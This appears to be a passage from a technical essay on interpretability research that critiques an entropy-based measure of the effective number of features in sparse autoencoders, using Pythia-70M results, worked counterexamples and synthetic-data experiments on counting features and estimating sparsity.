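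For Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, the measure was computed from existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents at each location. The effective number of features was highest in the feed-forward layers, lower in the residual stream, and lowest in the attention outputs. It grew in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final drop. It peaked at the second feed-forward layer, where the text gives 5,600 effective features from 21,000 active latents but a figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, or about 11 and 20 per neuron respectively. If the autoencoders are equally good at every location, the differences between locations may be informative even if the absolute numbers are wrong.

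*Superposition as Lossy Compression* recommends using F to compare networks measured in the same way. The limitations it lists include split and merged features, latents that have no role in the network's computation, features the autoencoder misses, and correlations between features.

### Is the effective number a number of neurons?

The paper also interprets F as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, so that superposition begins when F exceeds the width. A small example contradicts this. Suppose that four features have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

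F = exp(−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.1) ≈ 2.56

This interpretation implies that three neurons are more than enough, which is false if the four strengths vary independently. Any linear readout that recovers all four exactly needs four dimensions, because a matrix that passes through three dimensions has rank at most 3. A continuous nonlinear code can't recover them from three neurons either, because three coordinates cannot carry four independent continuous variables. Multiplying the three weaker features by 7 would make all the shares equal and raise F to 4, but four neurons are needed with or without this rescaling.

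F can also be too high. In the three-ray example, each feature has a third of the total activation, so F is 3, even though two neurons and a ReLU are enough to recover every feature's strength exactly.

The interpretation relies on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the average information needed per symbol to transmit symbols one at a time when their probabilities are known. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely symbols that would need the same average information. The theorem doesn't fit a layer, because a layer transmits several continuous strengths at once, and a feature's share of total activation is not the probability that it occurs instead of the others. F is better understood as a measure of how evenly activation is spread over the latents.

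### Tests on data with a known number of features

With synthetic data, one can check an estimate against the true n. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features shared 100 dimensions, and each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0. With equal firing rates, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed rates, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained 71% of the variance.

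The researchers supplied n as the size of the dictionary, so even the best result there isn't an estimate of n. A proper test would hide n from the method and vary it while keeping the width and L0 fixed. It would need some dictionaries that are too small and some that are too large, and firing rates with a long tail. Passing would show that the method can count features when activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions with rates like those in the test. It would not show that a language model's activations are like that, or that the tail of real firing rates continues in the same way beyond the rarest feature detected so far. Failure would be more conclusive, because the synthetic features in this experiment were independent of one another and real features are not, which probably makes real features harder to recover.

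A good estimate of sparsity doesn't give the number of features either. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) fitted sparse dictionaries to synthetic data and estimated the number of active features on an input, k, by dividing the sum of their strengths by the largest. The estimate was close to the truth up to about 20 active features and then levelled off, so it could not have confirmed an L0 of 200. It was fairly robust to changes in the total number of features, n, so it is useful for estimating k but contains little information about n.

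Deng and colleagues warn that the method may fail if features greatly outnumber dimensions, because the data then start to look Gaussian. This would be a problem for any estimate of n from activations alone, because the mean and covariance matrix determine a Gaussian distribution, and very different dictionaries can produce the same covariance matrix. For example, three evenly spaced rays in a plane can have the same covariance as a hundred. Telling them apart requires detecting the gaps between the rays, which takes more data and lower noise as the number of rays grows.
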